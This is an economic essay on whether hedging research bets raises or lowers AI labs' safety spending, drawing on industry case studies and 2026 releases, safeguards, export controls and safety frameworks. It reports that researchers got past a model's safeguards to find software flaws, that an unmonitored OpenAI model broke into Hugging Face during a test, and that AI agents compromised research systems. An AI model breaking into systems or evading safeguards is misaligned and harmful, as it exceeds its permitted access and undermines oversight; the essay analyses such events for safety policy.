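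Kim and colleagues suggest several reasons why early hedging failed. Early competitors were racing to show the first working product, and a firm with two programmes learned more slowly in each. Investors and budget committees could take a second programme as a sign that the firm doubted the first. Two programmes also covered only some of the possible winners while many designs were competing. If five designs are equally likely to win, a firm developing two of them has a 40 percent chance of holding the winner, whereas once only two designs remain, a firm developing both is certain to hold it.

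Kim and colleagues also expected hedging to work better in business groups, where a parent company can give each technology to a different subsidiary, but the evidence for this is weak. Late entrants in strong groups gained more LCD patents from backing both technologies, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was no such gain in plasma. A later policy brief, *When to Spread Technological Bets* (Kim and Chen, 2023), reports that groups did better when they pursued both technologies, while individual subsidiaries did better when they pursued one. That would reconcile much of the evidence, since a group can pursue both without dividing any one team's attention.

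None of these researchers could assign strategies to firms at random, so better-run firms may have been more likely to hedge late, or weaker ones to hedge early. Adjusting for size or past patents would not fully correct for that. Focusing on one design was also risky. Kim and Chen cite Sharp, which correctly chose LCD and pioneered it but still became a takeover target for Foxconn in 2016.

### Switching in computers and solar panels

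Personal computers went through a similar contest over the processor, the chip that runs the machine. Intel's x86 design became the standard, with more than half the market by 1988. Bayus and Agarwal (2007), in *The Role of Pre-Entry Experience, Entry Timing, and Product Technology Strategies*, followed 623 companies that made personal computers in the United States between 1974 and 1994, and estimated each firm's risk of leaving the industry in a given year. About two-thirds of those that entered before 1985 started with a processor other than x86. For these firms, much depended on whether they could switch to x86 later.

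Companies that already had another business had resources that helped them correct early mistakes, and at first they survived better than start-ups. That advantage reversed once x86 was the standard and survival depended on offering the newest generation of chips. The established companies' resources did not make them quick to adopt improvements, and they worried more than start-ups about taking sales from their own older machines.

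*Doomed from the start* (Tegarden, Hatfield and Echols, 1999) also found that personal computer makers could recover from a wrong first choice of design. Firms that switched to the dominant design were more likely to survive and had larger market shares. To the researchers' surprise, this held for later entrants as well as early ones. However, this evidence concerns switching designs, which a firm can do without paying for both at once. *Facing the uncertain environment from technological discontinuities* (Hatfield, Tegarden and Echols, 2001) later treated hedging as a technology strategy in its own right.

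In solar power, choosing the winning technology at the start helped firms much more. The main contest was between crystalline silicon, a technology from the 1950s that chip makers also use, and thin film, which was cheaper but less efficient. Furr and Kapoor (2018), in *Capabilities, technologies, and firm exit during industry shakeout*, studied how firms fared when silicon won. Furr writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *What Happens to Firms That Don’t Adopt Dominant Technologies?* that their sample was 218 start-ups and companies from other industries. Companies from other industries were 78 percent less likely to leave the solar industry if they had entered with crystalline silicon than if they had entered with something else.

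One possible reason for the difference from displays is that silicon was already mature, so a firm that committed to it early was less likely to be left with an obsolete version. Furr also stresses that silicon did not win on technical merit alone. Large Chinese firms entered, drove down its cost, and made it dominant before rival technologies could mature. A small firm's hedge on thin film might therefore have failed even if the technology had been sound.

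Some firms that chose thin film still survived. First Solar turned from the mainstream panel market to large power plants, where it controlled the design and could use its own panels. Others sold to boat owners and people living off the grid. The Chinese company Hanergy acquired several start-ups, and nearly half of all departures in the sample were acquisitions. Counting every departure as a failure would overstate the damage from a wrong choice, because the buyer often kept using the firm's knowledge.

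### When to commit to an unproven technology

These studies compare strategies after the winner is known. *Technology selection and commitment in new product development* (Krishnan and Bhattacharya, 2002) instead models the decision while a firm is still unsure. The firm can use a proven technology or a better one that may not work. It can also delay the choice, either by developing two versions of the product in parallel or by designing a single product that can take either technology.

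Krishnan and Bhattacharya use the example of a laptop that Dell began to design in late 1993. Dell could use a proven nickel battery or a new lithium-ion one from Sony, which lasted longer but could explode if overcharged. Sony was still testing a protective circuit. Krishnan and Bhattacharya put the chance of success at 60 percent, because three of the five battery experts on Dell's team expected the new battery to be ready. They expected gross profits of $495 million with nickel and $594 million with lithium, and development costs of $10 million. If Dell committed to lithium and it failed, the team would have to redo about 30 percent of the work and would launch about five months late.

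The table works out the profit in each case from their figures, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Lithium works | Lithium fails | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel now, with a lithium model 18 months later if it works | 525 | 485 | 509 |
| Lithium only | 584 | 408 | 514 |
| Both versions in parallel until launch | 574 | 475 | 534 |
| One laptop that takes either battery | 572 | 475 | 534 |

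Both hedges add about $20 million to the expected profit of the better single bet, but they are worth having only while the outcome is quite uncertain. On the same figures, developing both versions beats either single bet when the chance of success is between about 17 and 87 percent. Dell should start with nickel below that range and commit to lithium above it.

The two hedges also differ in when the firm should commit. Designing a laptop to take either battery costs Dell about 2 percent of profit, but waiting adds no further cost once the design is done, so Dell should choose the battery as late as possible. Developing two versions in parallel adds costs every month, especially near the end, when the firm pays for moulds and factory tools. The firm should drop one version once another test is unlikely to change the decision enough to justify the expense.

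Krishnan and Bhattacharya state this as a rule that a firm should stop testing when the variance of the estimated chance of success, divided by its mean, falls below a critical value. In their model, this ratio equals the amount by which one more good test would raise the estimate. For example, a team that has seen three good tests and two bad ones puts the chance of success at 60 percent, and one more good test would raise it to 67 percent. After fifteen good tests and ten bad ones, the estimate is still 60 percent, but another good test would raise it only to about 62 percent, so the team has much less to gain from testing again.

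Under the rule, Dell did not need to stop early, because $10 million was small compared with the possible profit. Dell in fact committed to lithium outright, Sony solved the problem, and the laptop sold well. That success doesn't show that the gamble was wise, because the same decision would have gone badly if the tests had failed. The model leaves out competitors and assumes that the supplier pays for the testing, so a firm that faces rivals or pays for its own experiments might commit sooner or later than the model implies.

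### What would carry over to AI labs

A lab's computing hardware is like the laptop that takes either battery, because the same chips can usually run a new design. Separate research teams are like parallel versions of a product. They cost little while they build prototypes but a lot once each needs a large training run, so a lab should decide which to drop before those runs begin. A lab with plenty of chips can wait longer, but it still has to find out which design works.

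The display studies suggest that hedging is hard partly because it divides managers' attention, a problem a rich lab cannot solve just by spending more. A world-model team whose managers care mainly about the language model may learn slowly even with a generous budget. The business-group results suggest that a separate unit with its own leaders could help. Safety researchers who divide their time among several designs might lose focus in the same way, though nobody has measured this in labs.

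If the current recipe stops improving, a lab that bet on it will still know what businesses want from AI agents, and much of that knowledge should apply to the next design. But the display firms profited from such knowledge only after they switched designs. Early success with the current recipe could also make a lab reluctant to adopt a better version of it, as happened to the early backers of LCD.

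The value of backing two research programmes depends largely on when the uncertainty ends, which a lab cannot know in advance. Kim and colleagues could divide firms at 1983 because they knew in hindsight which prototype had mattered. Diffusion models, world models and continual learning could all still replace the current recipe, so two programmes may cover only a fraction of the possibilities. If the field narrows to two serious candidates, backing both will become a much better hedge. If the current recipe keeps winning, the second programme may never earn back its cost, although the lab could not have known that when it funded the work.

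The comparison with AI labs is weaker on safety. Unlike a builder of nuclear reactors, a display maker that chose the wrong design mostly harmed its owners and staff, and its rivals could carry on. Display makers did not face a catastrophe that one company could cause and all would suffer. The studies measure survival, patents, products and profits, but not spending on safety.

Dell's battery is the closest parallel to AI labs, because a technical failure could also hurt customers. Krishnan and Bhattacharya treat an unsafe battery as one that is not ready, and count the lost sales and extra work but not the injuries. Even so, their figures imply that a hedge would reduce the temptation to ship an unsafe battery. If Dell had to reject the lithium battery shortly before launch, it would earn $176 million less with lithium as its only plan, and $99 million less with a nickel version ready. Dell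 would still have to run the safety test and believe a bad result.

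## The case that hedging raises safety spending

Safeguards can give a lab a fallback, much as a nickel version of its laptop could have given Dell one. A lab that doesn't know how dangerous its next model will be may end up with one it can't sell without safeguards. A second argument for early safety spending is that some harm can't be undone, and avoiding such harm is worth more when people expect to learn more before they have to decide. The first argument depends on the lab's sales and the second on who bears the harm, so they do not apply equally well to a private company.

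### Safeguards as the right to release

Suppose releasing a new model is worth 100 to a lab, safeguards cost 10, and the lab cannot release a model above danger level 5 without them. If the lab knows the danger level will be 4, safeguards are worth nothing, because it can release the model without them.

Now suppose the danger will be either 2 or 6, with equal chance. If it is 6, the lab cannot release the model without safeguards. Safeguards therefore have a 50% chance of enabling a release worth 100, which makes them worth 50, or 40 after their cost. The lab now has a reason to spend on safety, even though its average estimate of the danger is still 4.

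The example assumes that safeguards take so long to build that the lab must start before it has the test results. If it could build them overnight, waiting for the results would be cheaper.

However, greater uncertainty does not always make safeguards more valuable. The table shows their value before subtracting their cost, assuming the danger follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Standard deviation of the danger level | Value if the average danger is 4 | Value if the average danger is 6 |
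|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 |
| 1 | 16 | 84 |
| 2 | 31 | 69 |

If the lab's capability forecast averages 4, safeguards are worth their cost once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.8. If the forecast averages 6, the lab would buy safeguards even if it were certain, and uncertainty only adds a chance that it won't need them. Hedging therefore increases safety spending mainly on dangers that a lab thinks its next model probably won't pose.

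### What happened to three releases in 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access, for defensive work only, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 more in June. Anthropic hoped to release models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

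The April decision supports part of the argument, since a lab without adequate safeguards had a model it was unwilling to release. But a lab that had hedged fully would have had the safeguards ready. Anthropic had protected earlier models with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and it spent the two months after the decision extending them. The earlier classifiers resemble one of McGrath's small early stakes.

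Anthropic also decided for itself where to set the limit. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework for managing catastrophic risks. It is also unclear how many sales Anthropic gave up. Even in June, it planned to remove the successor model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity, so it probably could not have served everyone in April.

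Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general release on 9 June. Its classifiers send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic sold a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of approved organisations.

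In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related biology requests, but it was "no longer certain" that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. This fits the argument better than any other event of 2026, because Anthropic responded to uncertainty about the model's dangers by broadening its safeguards, and released the model sooner than it could have if it had waited to refine them.

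The prospect of release also drew people into safety work. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic moved researchers and engineers from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number working on safeguards against hacking. Some of them may already have been doing other safety work, and Anthropic does not say how many, so total safety spending may have risen by less than this suggests.

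The safeguards also made the product worse. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic responded in September with safeguards that would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 percent less often on cybersecurity.

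Commercial pressure led Anthropic to fund better safety research if the new classifiers were better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, but it reduced safety if Anthropic merely made them less sensitive. The number of interventions is not enough to determine which happened, because it does not show how many dangerous requests got through.

### The withdrawal in June

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it shut both models off for everyone. The government's letter did not specify its security concern, according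 to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. After the withdrawal, Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards had worked about as well as it intended, but they did not prevent the withdrawal.

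The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised government testers earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

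Accounts differ on why the government lifted the export controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports only that it did so after Anthropic added safeguards. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very worried about the model and were continuing a feud over how the military could use Claude.

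If the added safeguards persuaded officials, the episode supports the argument, since Anthropic regained the right to release by doing more safety work. If the officials' motive was political, Anthropic might have done better to spend the money on lobbying. The withdrawal did lead Anthropic to commit more resources to safety, but a lab that expects arbitrary decisions has less reason to build safeguards before the next decision.

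Other labs faced a similar problem. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what a lab must do to be sure of a release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

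A hidden standard can raise safety spending as well as lower it. Suppose a lab has a model that needs safeguards and would be worth 100 if released. Basic safeguards cost 10 and satisfy officials 60 percent of the time, while better ones cost 20 and satisfy them 90 percent of the time. The basic safeguards leave the lab with 50 on average and the better ones with 70, so it buys the better ones. But if officials also block 80 percent of models for unrelated reasons, the averages fall to 2 and −2, so the lab does better with the basic ones.

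### Keeping a choice open when harm would be permanent

The second argument would apply even if nobody could stop a lab from releasing a model. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where one choice is permanent and the decision-maker will know more later. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

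Publishing a model's weights is a good example, because anyone can keep a copy and the lab cannot take them back. Suppose that publishing now would bring benefits of 10 in the first year and 50 afterwards. After the first year, it would also cause harm of either 100 or nothing, with equal chance, and researchers will know which by the end of that year. The total benefit of 60 exceeds the average harm of 50, so publishing now looks worthwhile, with an average net gain of 10. If the lab waits a year, it loses the first year's benefit but can publish only if there will be no harm, for an average gain of 25.

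If the lab expected no news, waiting would be worth nothing, because the remaining benefits of 50 would only equal the average harm. The quasi-option value of not publishing yet is therefore the full 25. This value gives a lab reason to test models before releasing them, because tests bring the news sooner, and to give a few users access first.

A lab that keeps a model on its own computers retains some of this choice. Anthropic shut off two models for every user in June, which it could not have done if it had published their weights. It would also lose this ability if someone stole the weights, so the same reasoning supports spending on security. But withdrawing a model does not undo attacks already carried out with it, so the ability to withdraw it only partly substitutes for caution beforehand.

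### When prevention is irreversible too

Spending on prevention can also be irreversible, as when a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the pollution turns out to be harmless. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, published in 2000) models both irreversible damage, which is a reason to act early, and irreversible spending on prevention, which is a reason to wait.

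In the model, a pollutant builds up as long as emissions continue and fades at a rate δ a year. Each ton does damage of θ dollars a year, and θ fluctuates unpredictably. A government can end emissions permanently at a one-time cost of k for each ton a year. With a discount rate r and no upward or downward trend in θ, it should act once θ reaches

θ* = k × r × (r + δ) × γ / (γ − 1).

The part of the formula before γ is the threshold from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The number γ works like β in McDonald and Siegel's formula, so more uncertainty about the damage raises the threshold. In Pindyck's example, k is $6,667, r is 4 percent, and θ has a volatility of 20 percent a year, so γ is 2. The table applies the formula to his pollutant, which fades by 2 percent a year, and to one that never fades.

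| Pollutant | Threshold ignoring uncertainty | Threshold allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fades by 2 percent a year | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| Never fades | $10.67 | $21.33 |

If the damage is now $20 per ton, the government should act at once in both cases under an ordinary calculation. After accounting for uncertainty, it should wait in both, though only briefly if the damage is permanent. Permanent damage lowers the threshold for acting by a third, but uncertainty still doubles it.

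Pindyck explains that ending emissions commits society to the whole future cost of doing without them, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. In all his models, more uncertainty leads to more delay, though less so when damage lasts longer. He also describes work by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning leads a society to pollute less at first if prevention has no sunk cost, but could lead it to pollute more or less if some of the cost is sunk. In a later abstract, the economist Sims notes that the irreversibility of prevention often matters more than the irreversibility of damage.

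Pindyck's result would undermine the case for early safety spending if it applied directly to AI, but labs can reverse many precautions, and Pindyck accepts that it may be extreme to assume that a government can recover none of the cost. Anthropic, for example, made its biology filters very broad in June and announced less intrusive ones in September, which let it stop losing sales, though it could not recover those already lost. A short delay in taking precautions could also do much more harm than in Pindyck's example if a newly released model helped someone carry out a large attack.

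Suppose safeguards cost 30, a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and everyone will know in a year whether it is. If the lab can't recover any of the 30, it should buy safeguards now only if a real danger would do more than 120 of harm during a year without them. If the lab can recover 20 of the 30 when the danger turns out not to be real, that threshold falls to 40. Early caution therefore makes most sense where a lab can reverse it at little cost and where the harm could come quickly.

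Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a related argument about governments. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating for now but quickly build institutions, information channels and legal powers, because these take years to create. A lab could likewise train safety researchers and develop tests before it knows which restrictions to impose. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards team quickly by moving people it already employed, so that example does not show that a lab can skip this preparation.

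### Whose harm the lab counts

The calculations about permanent harm include all of the harm, whoever suffers it, but a private firm has a financial reason to count only the harm it would pay for. In the example of the published weights, suppose the lab keeps all the benefits but pays for only a tenth of the harm. Publishing at once is then worth 55 to the lab, and waiting is worth only 45. If the lab waited and got bad news, it would still publish, because it would earn 50 and pay only 10, so the news is worth nothing to it. The lab would wait only if it expected to pay for more than 70 percent of the harm.

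Anthropic's S-1 suggests that a lab might pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Anthropic could face legal claims, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, but it could not pay out more than it owned.

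An uninsured lab might take more care to prevent accidents it could afford, because it would bear the losses itself. Once the harm exceeds what the lab owns, however, a larger accident would not increase its losses. A company worth 1,000 loses 1,000 whether the harm is 2,000 or 100,000, so if the two accidents are equally likely, it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the worse one. Stricter liability could make a lab pay for more of the harm, but no more than the lab owns. An uninsured lab also has no insurer with money at stake to inspect its safeguards and charge more if they are poor.

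*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, since such filings are meant to inform investors. The company's account of its commercial pressures is more revealing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company also warns that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position.

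In April, Anthropic withheld a model that its own policy would have let it release. A defender of the labs could cite this as evidence that their leaders care about harm even when the labs wouldn't suffer for it. Concern for the public may well have been the reason, but Anthropic would also have lost customers and goodwill in Washington if investigators had traced a wave of attacks to the model. The decision therefore doesn't show how much weight the company gives to harm that wouldn't affect its own interests.

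The argument about the right to release depends less on the motives of lab leaders. Even a lab that would pay for none of the harm loses 100 if a government blocks its model, so it has a reason to spend on protecting other people. But this gives it a reason to address only the dangers that officials check, and only to the standard they demand. In June, for example, officials were reacting to one technique for getting Fable 5 to find software flaws, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block that technique.

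## The case that hedging lowers safety spending

A lab that doesn't know which design will win, or which dangerous abilities the next models will have, may save money by delaying safeguards until it finds out, just as it might delay a data centre. Its bets on new abilities also use chips and researchers that its safety teams could have used. Either effect alone could cut safety spending.

### Waiting to see which design wins

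Suppose four designs are equally likely to win, and each needs its own safeguards, which cost 10. A lab that prepares for all four now pays 40, and 30 of that goes on designs nobody will use. A lab that waits to see which design wins pays only 10, but it has no protection from the day that design comes into use until its safeguards are ready. If the expected harm in that period is valued at H, waiting costs 10 + H, so it is cheaper if H is below 30.

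The same threshold applies if the lab prepares early for only one or two of the designs. Early safeguards for one design cost 10 for certain and have a one in four chance of saving 10 + H later, so they are worth buying only if H exceeds 30. The threshold changes when one design is a clear favourite. If it has a 70 percent chance of winning and the others have 10 percent each, the lab should prepare early for the favourite once H exceeds about 4, and for the others only once H exceeds 90.

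Uncertainty about design can therefore raise or lower early spending. If H is 20, a lab with a clear favourite spends 10 early, while a lab facing four equal designs spends nothing. If H is 50, the lab with the favourite still spends 10, but the other prepares for all four designs and spends 40. The argument that hedging lowers safety spending holds only if the expected harm during the delay is modest, or the lab at least believes it is.

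That harm depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how much warning the lab gets, where "warning" is the time between learning which design will win and putting it into use. The table assumes an expected harm of 5 for each month without protection.

| Months to build safeguards | Months of warning | Months without protection | Expected harm | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | Wait |
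| 9 | 0 | 9 | 45 | Prepare for all four |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 25 | Wait |
| 18 | 4 | 14 | 70 | Prepare for all four |

Good tests can thus replace early safeguards, because a lab that sees a danger coming can start on them later. The lab could also hold the new model back until the safeguards are ready, losing sales instead of causing harm. It could then make the same comparison with lost sales in place of H. A lab that considered only its own costs, and expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, would delay the safeguards and release the model without them unless H exceeded 300.

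### Thresholds written into policy

If-then safety frameworks turn this reasoning into company policy. A lab names dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model shows one of them, so it doesn't have to pay for the most expensive ones until then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for abilities, and eight give conditions for halting development.

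Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The company described the safeguards for its next level of danger in detail but, as Anthropic (2026) explains, left later levels "largely undefined" because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need. It therefore avoided spending money on designing protection against abilities that might never arrive in the expected form, but it also had no specific list of later safeguards to start building.

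OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps most plainly. Before releasing a model that might cross a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign of danger. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study, for example by outside experts. Each kind of danger has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The group reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

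OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It did not specify any safeguards for the Critical level, but it promised to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, adds an alert threshold designed to trigger before a model reaches a critical capability level, the minimum abilities it would need to cause severe harm in a way Google has identified. When a model triggers the alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google normally releases it only after writing a safety case,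 a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and getting internal approval.

Google comes close to making the argument for waiting explicitly. It says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a given level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models more advanced than today's. But Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safety and security measures before models reach these levels.

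The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies less on fixed triggers. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding goals for its safety work in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models still pose and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

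Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic changed this partly because rivals might not pause too. It now promises to delay only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors are containing the risk. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

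### When the danger arrived before the safeguards

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that level in hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework and had paused its largest training run. Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

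This roughly illustrates the drawback of keeping the option to wait. OpenAI put off specifying safeguards for a danger that might have been years away, and later had to hold up a training run as a result, though the framework did at least give it a reason to stop. Nobody outside the company can say whether the delay was a greater burden than specifying the safeguards earlier would have been.

The breach in the title of Constantin's article is harder to defend. In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then rule protects people only if the lab notices that its condition has been met. In the table's terms, a lab that wrongly expects four months of warning will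 wait when it should prepare.

### Whether thresholds also force preparation

Defenders of the frameworks reply that a threshold gives a lab a reason to build safeguards early, since the lab earns nothing from a finished model until the promised safeguards are ready. Anthropic calls its policy an internal "forcing function" and credits it with the development of classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company's teams were already building these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the company activated them.

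This account comes from the company that wrote the policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. The threshold brought spending forward if Anthropic would otherwise have done little until an accident, but if it would have prepared for many dangers at once, the threshold meant it could put off some of that work.

Thresholds have also been harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic installed the safeguards anyway, so in this case doubt about the threshold increased safety spending. A lab that assumed its models were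 below the threshold until tests showed otherwise would have spent less under the same rule.

Defenders also value a published threshold as a promise that outsiders can check. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its own deadline. But outsiders can check a date much more easily than the strength of a safeguard. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

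Anthropic has a similar problem because its recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, while earlier versions listed specific controls. It plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but this review will not judge the results. Outside experts must assess the reasoning in a Risk Report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The other is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

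Both companies have started some work without waiting for a threshold. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched research projects on unusually strong security, one of its Roadmap goals, although in February it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate even entry-level AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model has scored on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

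### More bets on the same chips

A lab cannot quickly increase its supply of chips or experienced researchers, so each new capability bet takes some of them from other work. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing, and the results of any project grow with the square root of the computing it gets. If the lab values a capability project's results three times as highly as those of its safety work, its best split is 90 units for the project and 10 for safety. If it adds another capability project of equal value, the best amount for safety falls to about 5 units, even though the lab values safety as much as before. To keep safety at 10 units, the lab would have to buy another 90 units of computing.

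The argument therefore depends on a lab's total computing capacity staying fixed, or at least growing more slowly than its list of projects. Labs' capacity has grown very fast, but Anthropic still had to buy expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that short of capacity will notice when safety work displaces other projects.

OpenAI has estimated how much computing one such safeguard requires. After the Hugging Face breach, it extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and to all use of Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's estimate of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Monitoring must therefore take a smaller share of OpenAI's total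 computing. If the monitored work used 30 percent of its chips, monitoring would need another 6 percent.

Pausing a project does not necessarily free computing power for safety either. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power went to other uses. A lab with many capability projects will usually have another one that can use the spare chips.

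But having several projects also makes it easier to pause one. A lab with a single project would leave its chips idle, while a lab with several can move them to the next best use and lose only the difference in value. So a lab with many projects may give less compute to safety and yet be more willing to slow down a dangerous project.

### What cheaper computing does in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers divide computing between safety and performance. Each developer buys computing at a given price. It spends an amount Xₚ on performance, p, and an amount Xₛ on safety, s:

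p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how efficiently the developer uses computing, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow as it uses more. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it will not cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance that it won't. The winner receives 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If anyone does, nobody receives the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

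Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations with a formula, so they used a computer to find the spending levels at which no developer could do better by changing its own. When the developers were identical, cheaper computing made everyone less safe if θ was greater than α/β, and safer if θ was smaller. They checked this at many values but did not prove it.

Doubling a developer's computing for both purposes shows why, because it multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). The table starts from a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. It sets α and β at 0.5, so doubling raises safety when θ is below 1 and lowers it when θ is above 1.

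| θ | Change in the odds of no disaster | New chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 2.00 | 94.7% |
| 0 | × 1.41 | 92.7% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 90.0% |
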